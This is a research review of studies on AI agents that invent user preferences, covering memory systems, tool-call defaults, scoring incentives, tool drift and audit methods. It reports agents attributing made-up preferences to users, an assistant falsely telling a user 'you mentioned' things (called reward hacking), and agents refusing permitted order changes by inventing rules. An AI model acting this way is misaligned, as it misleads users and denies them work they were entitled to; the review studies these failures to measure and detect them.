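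In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models recorded at least some unconfirmed statements as plain facts about the user or as the user's preferences or decisions. The other combination stored none. On average, the models left out 74.0% of unconfirmed statements, kept 8.2% with their source, and recorded 17.8% as something the user had said or decided. They therefore avoided errors more often by leaving statements out than by keeping the source. About two-thirds of the unconfirmed statements they stored lost their source. That proportion was much the same when the team required the models to store the statement, but the number of errors tripled because the models left out fewer statements.

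Zhan and colleagues then gave agents the notes and a request that omitted the value in question. When the notes didn't say where the information came from, the agents acted on unconfirmed statements in 50.3% of cases and on confirmed ones in 49.4%. These rates were bound to be similar because the two notes were identical. In a more informative test, the notes did state the source, but the agents still acted on 40.5% of the unconfirmed statements, against 53.6% of the confirmed ones, so they mostly disregarded the warning.

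### Suggestions the user ignored

People often move on from an assistant's suggestion without answering it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied how agents later treat these unanswered suggestions. In one case, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user changed the subject by asking when their passport expired. LangMem, a memory system that extracts notes from conversations, recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks and cited as an example a purchase the user had supposedly chosen. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed this preference without checking. One explained its choice as "per your preference for author narration over celebrity reads".

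The note included a specific invented preference and an example to support it, so an agent with only the note would have had no reason to doubt it. Someone would have to check the original conversation to find that the preference came only from the assistant.

The study, published in October 2026, has 160 scenarios of this kind. Half concern preferences, and the rest concern tasks the assistant offers to take over or conventions it offers to follow. Each scenario has five versions, for 800 tests in total. In four of them, the user accepts the suggestion, ignores it, accepts it only for certain situations, or accepts it and later changes their mind. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the suggestion. The conversations cover 18 sessions over several months, and the later request is the same in all five versions. An agent should act directly if the user accepted the suggestion, but ask first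 if the user ignored it.

The main score, sensitivity, is the share of matched pairs in which the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always asks. Chen and colleagues tested small GPT, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek models with four memory systems, with the complete conversation history, and with no memory. No combination scored above 0.23. With the complete history, the scores were between 0.03 and 0.14, even though that history included the user's response to the suggestion. Larger models might do better, but the study didn't test them in this role.

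With the complete history, agents carried out an action 23 to 44 percentage points more often when the assistant had once suggested it and the user had ignored the suggestion than when the assistant had never suggested it. The user had expressed no greater wish for the action when the assistant had suggested it, so the difference shows the influence of the assistant's own words.

Agents also made mistakes when a user accepted something only within limits. One user agreed to have video switched on only for calls with Leah, but three of the four agents with the complete history also switched it on for a call with an editor called Priya. This is the same error as applying a concert rule to a restaurant, except that here the user had stated the limit.

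The errors arose at different stages in different systems. LangMem's most common fault was losing the user's response when it wrote the note, as with the audiobooks. A-Mem usually stored the response but failed to retrieve it, perhaps because a short reply like "yes, do that" shares few words with a later request. When the agent was given the complete history, most errors occurred even though the evidence was in its context. A better memory would therefore fix only some of the errors.

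Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their built-in memory systems. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Assistant and model | Ignored suggestions kept in memory | Of those, recorded as fact | Share of all ignored suggestions recorded as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 40% |
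| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 19% |

Ignored suggestions that entered memory nearly always appeared there as confirmed information or facts about the user. The assistants carried out ignored suggestions 4 to 14 percentage points more often with memory than without it. Memory also had the intended effect of making them ask 6 to 24 points less often for confirmation of things the user had already accepted.

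The main scoring marks an agent wrong for acting on an ignored suggestion, even if the agent says it is making an assumption. Human annotators disagreed about these cases. When Chen and colleagues accepted such disclosures, Hermes with the Qwen model improved from 0.21 to 0.37, while OpenJarvis didn't improve. So some of Hermes's errors were closer to disclosed assumptions than to fabricated preferences.

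Real conversations are also less clear-cut than the scenarios. A sample from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, contained 395 suggestions by assistants about how they would proceed. Users most often carried on in a way that implied agreement without stating it (41%). They ignored 24% of the suggestions and explicitly accepted 7% without conditions.

To test how memory systems treat implied agreement, the team rewrote 40 of the scenarios. In one, the assistant offers to register the user for in-person sessions, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." The user seems happy to attend this time but hasn't asked for in-person sessions in future. Of the suggestions it kept, LangMem recorded 79% as general preferences after implied agreement and 77% after no response. For Mem0, another memory system, the figures were 22% and 10%, so the same conversation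 could produce a standing preference in one system but not the other.

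## Why agents fall back on generic defaults

A stored note can explain why a second agent sets `min_rating=4.5`, but not why the first agent did so when the history contained nothing about ratings. Researchers have looked for the cause in the forms agents fill in, how developers score and train them, their reasoning, and other information that competes with the user's preferences. A few teams changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on the agent's choices. Others read failed runs, which can reveal a pattern but not its cause. Some explanations have been argued for but not yet tested.

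### Forms that arrive filled in

Software often requires a value, so the agent supplies one. A function won't run without its required arguments, and a booking form may already show two guests and tomorrow's date when the agent opens it. The silent defaults in iPrefBench fit this explanation, but Ning and colleagues did not repeat those tasks with empty fields, so it is unclear whether an agent that found the party size blank would have asked Jordan or entered 2.

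When the team added a step for the agent to ask questions before starting, Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 85% of the ask-only details instead of 26%, so it could recognise most of the gaps when it wasn't yet operating an app. But the new step also told the agent to ask about every important detail it could not settle from the log, so asking before starting may not explain the whole increase.

The ordinary instructions told the agent to ask rather than guess about important details, but also to "make the best grounded attempt" when unsure how a screen worked, and to keep trying other approaches rather than stop early. A model could easily apply this advice about operating screens to details it should ask the user about, such as party size. All seven agents received the same instructions, so the results can't show whether any of them did this.

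There is also some evidence that the demand for a complete call is not the main cause. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how stored facts about a user's private life affect work-related tool calls. In the main tests, the models had to answer with a call. When they were allowed to reply in conversation instead, they still rarely asked for clarification and mostly went straight to the call. In Persona2Web, by contrast, five models guessed when run in one browser framework and asked when run in the other, but the frameworks differ in too many ways to show which feature was responsible.

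### Scores that pay for guesses

Developers' scoring methods may have taught models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about facts. The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

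The second part concerns the tests developers use afterwards. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues support this with mathematics and a survey of scoring rules, but they did not train models under different rules and compare them.

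The pretraining argument applies only loosely to preferences. A user's price limit is as arbitrary as a birthday, but a guessed birthday is right about one time in 365, while a popular preference might suit seven users in ten. The agent has also correctly learned that most people like well-reviewed hotels, but it mistakenly attributes that general fact to a particular person. Unlike a birthday, the preference may also not exist, since many users have no minimum rating.

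The scoring argument carries over better, but it depends on whether anyone answers the agent's questions. The table gives the average score for guessing and for asking, assuming the agent does everything else correctly.

| Scoring rule | Guess | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One point for a correct result; nobody answers questions | p | 0 |
| One point for a correct result; the user answers | p | 1 |
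| The same, with k points deducted for each question | p | 1 − k |
| One point for a correct guess, t/(1 − t) deducted for a wrong one, nothing for a question | p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) | 0 |

APOLLO uses the first rule, under which guessing is always the best strategy. iPrefBench's success rate follows the second, under which asking is best unless the agent is certain, yet its agents asked only 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. iPrefBench's scoring can't have caused this habit, so if scoring is the cause, the models must have acquired the habit earlier. Ning and colleagues similarly describe the errors as typical of agents optimised to work autonomously. They base this on the similar mix of errors in two models, but did not examine how either was trained. For preferences, the scoring explanation is therefore an argument that hasn't been tested directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model,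 one with a user who answers questions and one without, and compare how often each invents values when the history is empty.

Under the third rule, using a default that suits 70% of users scores higher on average than asking if the deduction for asking is more than 0.3 points. The last rule is the remedy Kalai and colleagues propose for factual tests. The test sets a confidence threshold t and penalises wrong answers so that guessing raises the expected score only if p is above t. The agent in the earlier hotel example needed to be 97.5% sure before it silently hid hotels. With t at 0.975, a wrong filter would lose 39 times as many points as a right one gains.

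Generic defaults performed well in an experiment on writing style. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* reports scores on a scale where 0 is an answer written without any information about the user's preferences and 100 is one written with all of it. Answers based on a population's average preferences, written without asking the user anything, scored between 72 and 82 in four subject areas. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask five questions first scored lower in three of the four. The paper's own statistical method of choosing questions beat the averages by only four to six points. Training a model on such a score would therefore do little to reward asking. However, the averages came from complete preference profiles for similar tasks, and a model's own assumptions about a typical user may be less accurate.

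### Users who never object

A model trained in conversation also learns from how its partner responds, and the partner is usually another language model. The "You mentioned" questions described earlier come from this kind of training. The assistant was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for how well its final answer suited the user. It had a list of possible preferences to ask about. The simulated user was cooperative and added a sentence or two to each reply.

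In the published conversation, the user is an instrument maker from Kraków who wants a medical case explained through recognisable patterns and at his own pace. The assistant asks about neither preference. It begins all five questions by telling him he has mentioned something else, such as a preference for collaborative problem solving. He answers "I don't have a strong preference about that" or "whatever you think is best", and never points out that he hadn't mentioned these things.

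*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* calls this reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended job. The user didn't complain, so false claims went unpenalised. That may explain why training didn't remove the habit, but it explains less well how the habit began. Four of the five questions produced no useful information, so the phrase doesn't seem to have brought the assistant much reward either. The preferences it attributed to the user came from the developer's list, so it may instead have confused that list with the user's own words.

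The published conversations from two other versions of the assistant contain no such claims. In one version, the assistant had the list and asked for ratings from 1 to 5, but the user gave minimal answers. In the other, it had no list and asked general questions. Because the versions differed in several ways at once, comparing them can't show that the cooperative user caused the false claims. The claims were observed, but the explanation for them is untested. They also arose in a side experiment, while the paper's main comparisons used the version whose user gave minimal answers.

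In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite a simulated user's personality, keeping the versions that made the agent fail more often. Other models checked that the user still pursued the original goal and that the task remained solvable. The team tested seven agents in four domains, and all 28 combinations scored lower with the rewritten users, by a median of 22.9 points.

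One of their examples closely resembles the invented rating filter. A user wants a program that describes the weather in words like "cold" and "breezy". The agent asks which units to use and whether the user wants specific cut-offs. The ordinary simulated user supplies exact ones, but the rewritten user replies only that the units weren't specified and that a simple phrase will do. The agent asks nothing more and invents a scale on which temperatures below 32 degrees are "freezing" and those from 32 to 50 are "cold". For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, the correct output is "cold and gentle", but the agent's program produces "freezing with a light breeze".

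The agent had at least asked, and many programmers would have taken that reply as permission to choose. It also wrote in the program that it was assuming Fahrenheit and miles per hour. But it didn't say that it had chosen the cut-offs itself, and the user would have supplied them if asked again.

The study describes a different error, "spurious constraint inference", in which the agent invents a rule about what is allowed. This can occur when the user reveals several wishes one at a time, or words a request differently from the company's policy. The agent concludes without evidence that the wishes can't be combined, and refuses something it could have done. In one case, a shopper wanted to change both the delivery address and the laptop in an order. The agent insisted that it could make only one change, although it had made both for the ordinary user. Like a fabricated preference, the false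 rule limits the user's options without evidence, but the agent doesn't attribute the rule to the user.

Xie and colleagues identified their failure types from 139 pairs of runs, each with one success and one failure on the same task. They chose the pairs to diagnose failures and caution that the sample can't be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. They also describe the links between particular user behaviours and errors as associations. Their intervention shows that testing with cooperative users conceals weaknesses, but it didn't test whether training with such users creates them. The size of the effect depended on the model playing the user. In a telecoms test, GPT-5.4's score fell by 25 points with the original simulator but by only 4 or 5 when other models played the same personalities.

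### Reasoning that ends in a guess

A model that reasons before it acts may still fail to ask about missing information. In iPrefBench, Qwen3.8-27B often wrote "should I ask?" but then justified a guess or read too much into Jordan's past behaviour. Ning and colleagues observed this in the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its choice.

In APOLLO, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of explicit reasoning by running the same models with it switched on and off. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 34.7% to 44.2%. The gain was 2 points with the shortest histories and 11 with the longest, which suggests that reasoning helped the model find the preference among unrelated material. Accuracy rose from 47% to 63% when the user had stated the preference, but only from 25% to 30% when they had shown it without stating it. Reasoning did not improve the average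 accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The share of failures due to invented preferences barely changed, but with only 50 failures examined in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real change of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Every history in APOLLO also contained the relevant preference, so the experiment shows that reasoning can help an agent find evidence, but not whether it makes an agent more or less likely to ask the user when there is none.

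### Competition from other criteria

Agents can also miss a preference that the evidence supports. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents 480 tasks on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map service. The correct result depended on preferences that the agent could learn only from recordings of the user's earlier sessions. With the team's method for retrieving and interpreting those recordings, the best agent succeeded in 15.6% of tasks. When the team told agents the relevant preference, the best one succeeded in 82.9%. Two people who watched a sample of 60 recordings identified the preference in 86% of cases on average, so the evidence was usually clear enough for a human.

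One of the most frequent errors was confusing filtering with sorting. The user wanted to see only certain products, but the agent concluded that they wanted the products in a certain order, such as by price or name. It replaced a real requirement with a common way of browsing a shop. This is almost the reverse of the hotel agent's mistake, because the user was shown too much instead of too little. Shin and colleagues observed the pattern in failed runs but did not test what caused it.

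One experiment tested what happens when several true preferences compete. Agents received either only the preference that the task required or the user's whole profile. With the whole profile, success rates were 15 to 21 percentage points lower across six models. Everything in the profile was accurate, so the drop came from having to work out which entries mattered.

The request itself can also compete with the user's preferences. *PMRecBench* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of real users to build 510 requests for clothes or films. Each request combined text with pictures, such as a photograph of a garment whose pattern the user wanted. Agents ranked 30 candidates, including one that met the request and that the user later rated highly. Five others also met the request, but the user had disliked them or never tried them. The score for following preferences comes from comparing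 the highly rated candidate with each of these five, and is the share of comparisons in which the agent ranked it higher.

Agents did well on this measure when they had information only about the user's past ratings. When the team added the request, the score fell by about 4 to 8 points on average, depending on domain and model. The request gave the agents no reason to demote the favourite, because all six items satisfied it equally. Overall rankings still improved, since the agents could now rule out items that didn't match the request. In the failed runs the team examined, agents sometimes put resemblance to the picture ahead of the user's history. Using more powerful commercial models didn't solve the problem, as they followed preferences less well than the open model Gemma-4-31B.

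This is good evidence that one kind of information can displace another, although the score counts items the user never tried as unwanted. In the hotel example, the words "near the airport" might similarly distract an agent from weak evidence about price. But Zhang's and Shin's teams both tested users with real preferences, so their results help explain how an agent loses a preference more than why it would invent one for a user who has none.

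### What happens inside the model

The most detailed causal evidence comes from work on memory-induced tool-drift, in which a user's real preference in one part of life alters an agent's tool call in an unrelated task. In one example, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive" when asked to merge a large product catalogue.

Dabas and colleagues wrote 105 such scenarios, covering five traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields. They ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected the trait. Let P\* be the set of arguments that matter for the task, and D the subset that became worse than they had been without memories. The degradation rate is

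r = |D| / |P\*|

In the catalogue example, the memories changed two of the three important arguments: validation went from "comprehensive" to "quick" and duplicate detection from "deep" to "fuzzy". The agent still made a backup, so r was 2/3. Across eight models, average rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The task and tool stayed the same, so the content of the memories caused the difference.

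These rates don't show how often drift happens in ordinary use, because a language model revised the scenarios over as many as four attempts to produce as much drift in GPT-5.2 as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the team replaced them with memories of the same trait from other scenarios, with no shared words, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

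The team also ran an automated scan of 6,062 real, public tools, which flagged 608 whose arguments matched a personality trait or had everyday meanings, such as a "visibility" setting that can be public or private. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged. The design of a tool's arguments therefore predicts where drift is possible, at least when someone is trying to induce it.

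To see what happens inside a model, Dabas and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They wrote the tool call for the model up to the point where it had to choose a critical value, and recorded its activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer on the way to the next word. They first did this with an explicit instruction to act on a trait, such as impatience, and with an instruction to do the opposite. The difference between the two average activations gives a direction, v, that represents the trait. They then removed the instructions and measured how far the memories alone moved the activations along it:

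shift = (a_memory − a_none) · v / ‖v‖

Here a_memory and a_none are the activations with and without memories. For all five traits, the trait memories moved the model further in this direction than neutral memories did. A memory about skimming novels thus had a similar effect to an instruction to work fast.

The team then took 66 scenarios where the memories had changed the model's choice and pushed the activations the opposite way at the moment of decision. This restored the correct value in 49 of them (74%). They had calculated each direction from other scenarios, so it wasn't tailored to the one being tested. The result shows that the direction controls the argument, but it doesn't prove that the memories work only through that direction, because a push towards caution might correct a careless value whatever its cause.

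The team also measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of its input. Adding trait memories shifted attention towards the memories and formatting markers and away from the request, the tool's description and the partly written call. Memories that shared words with the argument received especially high weights. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced drift from 0.33 to 0.24, so shared vocabulary caused part of the effect but not most of it.

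This evidence concerns real preferences applied in the wrong place, in cases designed to be difficult, and the internal analysis covers only one model, so it supports an account of fabricated preferences only by analogy. The analogy is also imperfect because the study uses the model's choices without memories as its baseline, while the hotel agent's error is itself a choice made without memories. Dabas and colleagues suspect that developers reward personalisation heavily during training and rarely penalise its misuse, but they did not test this. A more direct experiment would stop a model just after it had written `min_rating=`, with nothing about ratings in the history, and examine what makes it favour 4.5.

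## How to detect and measure invented preferences

A developer can count how often an agent writes `min_rating=4.5` without evidence, even if nobody knows why. The developer needs the agent's tool calls, the history exactly as the agent saw it, and everything the agent told the user before it booked or paid. If the agent works from stored notes, the developer also needs the conversations they came from, since the notes may contain preferences invented earlier.

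### An audit in four steps

1. List every argument that can express a preference, including those the agent left empty.
2. For each one that the user's request left open, write down the value that the history supports, or note that it supports none. Do this before looking at the agent's value.
3. Compare the agent's value with the evidence and label its provenance: inferred, asked for or assumed.
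4. For each assumed value, check whether the agent disclosed it.

Yin and colleagues have a workable rule for the first step. They include an argument if its value could change with the request, the history or the user's stable preferences, as a budget or a ranking criterion could. They leave out technical arguments, such as request identifiers and the number of results per page. The number of results per page may be worth including, though, because an agent that requests five results and never requests more hides the other 35 hotels as effectively as a filter does.

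The second step takes more than a text search. In 1,376 of the 4,695 cases in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, the reference value appears nowhere in the history, so a search for it would label all of those answers unsupported. A text search can also find support where there is none, since "150" might match a house number. Yoon and colleagues listed in advance which values express the same preference in different tools. For example, a cheap restaurant, a compact car, a shared ride and a one- or two-star hotel all count as signs of thrift. An auditor can draw up a similar list, although each entry assumes that a taste carries over from one kind of purchase to another.

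A program can do some of the sorting in the third step. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines five "derivation paths" for the values in tool calls and assigns each value the first path that fits. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Path | Where the value appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | In the part of the conversation and earlier calls that the checker can see | `near="airport"`, from the request |
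| History-only | Only in a part that the checker can't see | A hotel's ID number from a long list of results |
| Format | In the history, but in another form | "5 May" rewritten as a numerical date |
| Default | In the tool's description, as the preset value | `guests=2` |
| No source | Nowhere | `min_rating=4.5` |

A person still has to review the labels. Economy class for the thrifty traveller would count as "no source", though it is a sound inference. An invented value can also be labelled "visible", because that label covers values from the agent's own earlier calls. If the agent makes up 4.5 in one search and repeats it in the next, the second 4.5 has a visible source. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, links each argument to the earlier occurrence it reuses. An auditor could follow such links back to where a value first appeared.

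In the fourth step, the auditor looks for a statement that names the value, presents it as the agent's own choice and reaches the user before any payment. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for replies built around a preference that the assistant has assumed without saying so. A line such as "based on your preference for highly rated hotels" doesn't count as disclosure, because it attributes the filter to the user.

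### Three comparison tests

The audit establishes whether the evidence supports a value, but not whether the agent used that evidence. A developer can test whether it did by keeping the request, model and tools fixed and changing only the history. The developer can remove the history, replace it with another user's, or delete only the records that seem to support the value. A value that stays the same after all three changes is probably a generic default.

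Each condition needs many runs because outputs can vary even when nothing has changed, as *ConMem* (2026) warns in describing paired runs with and without a memory. Suppose a developer runs the hotel search 20 times in each condition, and that the other user pays about $300 a night and often picks hotels rated below 4.

| History the agent sees | Runs with `min_rating=4.5` | Runs with `max_price=150` |
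|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 15 | 12 |
| None | 14 | 1 |
| Another user's | 15 | 0 |
| The user's own, without the three hotel bookings | 16 | 1 |

The agent sets the rating filter about equally often whatever it knows about the user, so 4.5 is a generic default. The price limit disappears when the three bookings are removed, so the agent apparently derived it from them. It is still an invention, because those bookings don't support a ceiling of $150. The comparison tests will miss any invention that starts from something real in the history. With 20 runs, a rate of 75% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so small differences between conditions mean little.

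A value can also survive the tests and be well supported. If a user ticks 4.5 on every booking, an agent that always chooses 4.5 gives them what they want, but not because it has learned anything about them. The tests are therefore most useful for explaining values that have already failed the audit.

Removing a user's history only at test time can exaggerate its importance. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons for a language model to sort news articles into 15 categories, using six articles from the user's past. Accuracy was 79.4% with the history and 74.5% when they removed it only for the test, a drop of 4.8 points. A model trained without any history reached 77.1%, so the history added only 2.3 points. The rest of the drop came from removing something the model had learned to rely on. Similarly, a booking agent might stop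 and ask the user only because its instructions tell it to consult a history that is now empty, so the developer should rewrite the instructions for the test without history.

The request itself may also reveal the answer. "Somewhere nice near the airport" hints at a high rating even without the user's history. Some benchmark designers test models without the history to find such hints. *HorizonBench* (2026) puts each test question to five models that can't see the full history, to check whether surface cues are enough to answer it.

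Replacing a user's history with someone else's changes the topics as well as the person. When Romanova and colleagues substituted a random user's articles, accuracy fell by 10.1 points. When they gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, accuracy was 8.7 points lower with a random user's labels than with the user's own. That is 86% of the original drop, so most of it could reflect a change of topic. With a similar user's history, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. For users the model had not seen in training, that last drop was 0.65 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

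These results concern news articles and small models, but a booking agent faces the same problem if the other user has only ever ordered groceries. *PRIME* (2025) swapped in users at four levels of similarity, and performance fell at every level, which is better evidence than a single random swap. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise method, replacing one record with another user's record on the same subject and leaving the rest of the profile alone. The two records are matched for relevance, length and date, but not for what the user did. In the hotel example, this could mean replacing a $90 booking with someone else's $300 booking in the same city. The replacement should support a different value from the one under test, because otherwise the agent could have a good reason to keep its value.

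Deleting the evidence for a preference often fails because some of it remains. A survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), notes that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the interaction behind it is gone, so the developer has to rebuild the agent's notes from the reduced history. Several records may also support the same preference. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most about half a point.

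Deletion also shortens the history, which could itself affect the agent. *PersEvalBench* controlled for this when testing how models grade personalised replies. Removing the relevant turns of a conversation made the graders wrongly criticise good replies 55.2 percentage points more often. Removing the same number of unrelated turns changed that rate by only 2.0 points.

Finally, a value that stays the same through every change to the history may come from the software. If the search form is preset to 4.5, the developer can change the preset to 3 and run the search again. If the agent now submits 3, it was passing on a silent default.

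### Choosing a denominator

The same audit can produce several rates of invention. As an illustration, suppose it covers 600 open slots, meaning arguments that can express a preference and that the user's request left unspecified.

| | Slots | Filled correctly | Filled wrongly | Left empty or asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History supports a value | 240 | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| History supports no value | 360 | – | 90 filled without support | 270 |

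The agent filled 90 of the 360 unsupported slots, so it invented a value in 25% of the cases where it could have. It filled 300 slots in total, so 30% of the values it supplied were invented. If the developer also counts the 30 wrong values on supported slots, that share rises to 120/300, or 40%.

The 40% is an upper limit because an agent that enters the wrong value despite having evidence may have misread a record or followed an old habit rather than invented a preference. If the agent's reasoning shows that 10 of these 30 cases were inventions, the rate is 100/300, or 33%.

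The rate per unsupported slot is the best measure of the agent's tendency to invent, because it doesn't depend on how many supported slots the test contains. Suppose a second test has the same 240 supported slots but only 60 unsupported ones, and the agent behaves as before. It fills 15 of the 60, which is still 25%. But it now supplies 225 values, so the rate per filled slot falls from 30% to under 7%. Users can judge from this second rate how far to trust the values they see, but it will change whenever the mix of requests does.

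The published figures therefore can't be ranked. APOLLO's 48% for GPT-4o is a share of failed runs, MirageBench's 41.6% is a share of all claims about the user, and ShopSimulator's 35.7% is a share of personalisation errors. To convert any of them to a rate per unsupported slot, we would need to know how many such slots there were and how many the agent left unfilled. MirageBench has no such number, because a letter of recommendation has no fixed set of slots. A study of tool calls could publish all the counts in the table above and let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

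Slots from the same run are also not independent, because an agent that guesses the rating will probably guess the price too. With 360 independent slots, a rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The true margin is wider, and a developer can estimate it by resampling whole tasks or users instead of single slots.

### Whether a lucky guess counts

Suppose 54 of the 90 unsupported values happen to be what the users wanted. Outcome scoring compares each value with the user's true preference, so it counts 36 errors, or 10% of the unsupported slots. Evidence scoring checks whether the agent had grounds for each value, so it counts all 90 as errors, or 25%.

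Most of the benchmarks with a simulated user or a reference answer, including UserToolBench with its exact matching, score outcomes. MirageBench, by Sun and colleagues, scores evidence instead. Ning and colleagues score outcomes but acknowledge that an agent may guess a detail correctly by luck, which is one reason they also measure whether it asked.

The best argument for outcome scoring is that some guesses are better than others. An agent whose unsupported values suit 95% of users does far less harm than one whose values suit 50%, but evidence scoring treats both the same. Outcome scoring also avoids arguments about how much evidence is enough. Even careful readers can disagree about how to use what is known about a user. In *PersEvalBench*, two people decided whether each fact about a user should be ignored, should inform the reply or should determine it. After they had settled their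 differences, their answers matched the designers' in only 86.3% of cases.

However, the number of lucky guesses depends on which users are in the test. If the next group has less common tastes, only 18 of the same 90 values might be right, and the error rate would double from 10% to 20% even though the agent behaved the same way. The rate also depends on whether the benchmark's designers avoided the app's presets, as iPrefBench's did.

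Evidence scoring is also easier to apply to real logs, which rarely record what the user would have preferred. It is the better measure of how often an agent invents preferences. When the user's true preferences are known, the share of lucky guesses is also worth reporting, because it helps estimate how much harm the inventions do.

### How far to trust a judge model

Labelling thousands of arguments by hand is expensive, so most developers will want a judge model to do it. The most direct test of such judges is *PersEvalBench* (October 2026), by researchers at Amazon and two universities. It has 403 scenarios, each with a conversation history, a new request, one appropriate reply and one reply with a deliberate error. The judge sees one reply at a time and decides whether it uses the history appropriately, too little or too much.

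The errors fall into three families. In under-personalisation, the assistant ignores or violates a preference that applies. In over-personalisation, it uses irrelevant information or draws an inference that the history doesn't support. In misapplied-state errors, it follows an outdated preference or gives a current one the wrong weight. Two people judged the replies to 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models. The table gives the percentage of errors that each judge recognised and, in the last row, the percentage of good replies that each judge wrongly criticised.

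| | Average of two people | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-personalisation | 94.4 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Over-personalisation | 56.3 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Misapplied state | 81.3 | 70.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 29.2 |
| False alarms | 5.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The gap between people and models is widest for under-personalisation, where a reply neglects a preference rather than inventing one. Over-personalisation includes invented preferences, and two of the models recognised 62.5% and 50% of these errors, more than the people did. Kimi K2.5 had the best score of the four models in every family of errors, but it also criticised about a quarter of the good replies. Each family had only 24 to 40 errors, and the public version omits the results of a fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

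Across all 403 scenarios, the four judges recognised between 63% and 91% of the unsupported inferences. They still recognised 75% on average when they saw only the request and the reply, with no history to check the inferences against. The wording probably gave the inferences away, because the designers had required each one to have a visible effect on the recommendation. An audit of invented preferences would not have that clue when the only sign of a preference is a bare parameter such as `min_rating=4.5`.

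The judges also mislabelled 26.6% of under-personalised replies as using the history too much. A developer who counted every such verdict as an invented preference would therefore include some replies that used the history too little. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly. Asking the judges to identify the evidence first made them catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

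The choice of judge can change an audit's result considerably. In the worked example, 90 of the 300 filled slots were inventions, a true rate of 30%. Suppose each judge flags inventions and supported values at the same rates as in the full set of scenarios. Kimi K2.5 recognised 90.7% of unsupported inferences and had a false-alarm rate of 24.6%. It would flag about 82 of the 90 inventions and 52 of the 210 supported values, and so report a rate of 44%. Qwen3-32B, which rarely criticises anything, would report 21%.

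A developer can correct for this by labelling a sample of the agent's calls by hand. If r is the share of inventions that the judge recognises in the sample and a is its false-alarm rate, then

true rate = (reported rate − a) / (r − a)

For Kimi K2.5, this gives (0.444 − 0.246) / (0.907 − 0.246) = 0.30. The correction depends on the accuracy of the hand labels, which probably contain errors too, judging by the two people's scores on over-personalisation.

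Ma and colleagues tested judges on single arguments in tool calls, which is closer to the audit described here. Their seven judges tended to accept values stated in the input and reject others. They accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values from the conversation, even when they could read the default in the tool's description. In another test, the team cut off the text containing the right value and left a wrong one visible, and all four judges ranked the wrong value higher. Such a judge would probably report sound inferences as inventions and overlook an invented rating that an earlier agent had written into the user's notes.

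Helping the judge look for support made its judgements worse. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the history and added the surrounding text to the judge's input. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of them. It worked better to have a separate model read the full history, without seeing the agent's value, and write down the value it expected and where that came from. With this note, the judges scored above 98 at separating right from wrong values in the hidden-source test, where 50 is chance. The second step of the audit follows the same order. However, every argument in these tests had a correct value, so the tests don't show whether the separate model would write "none" for a user with no rating preference or invent one, such as 4.5.

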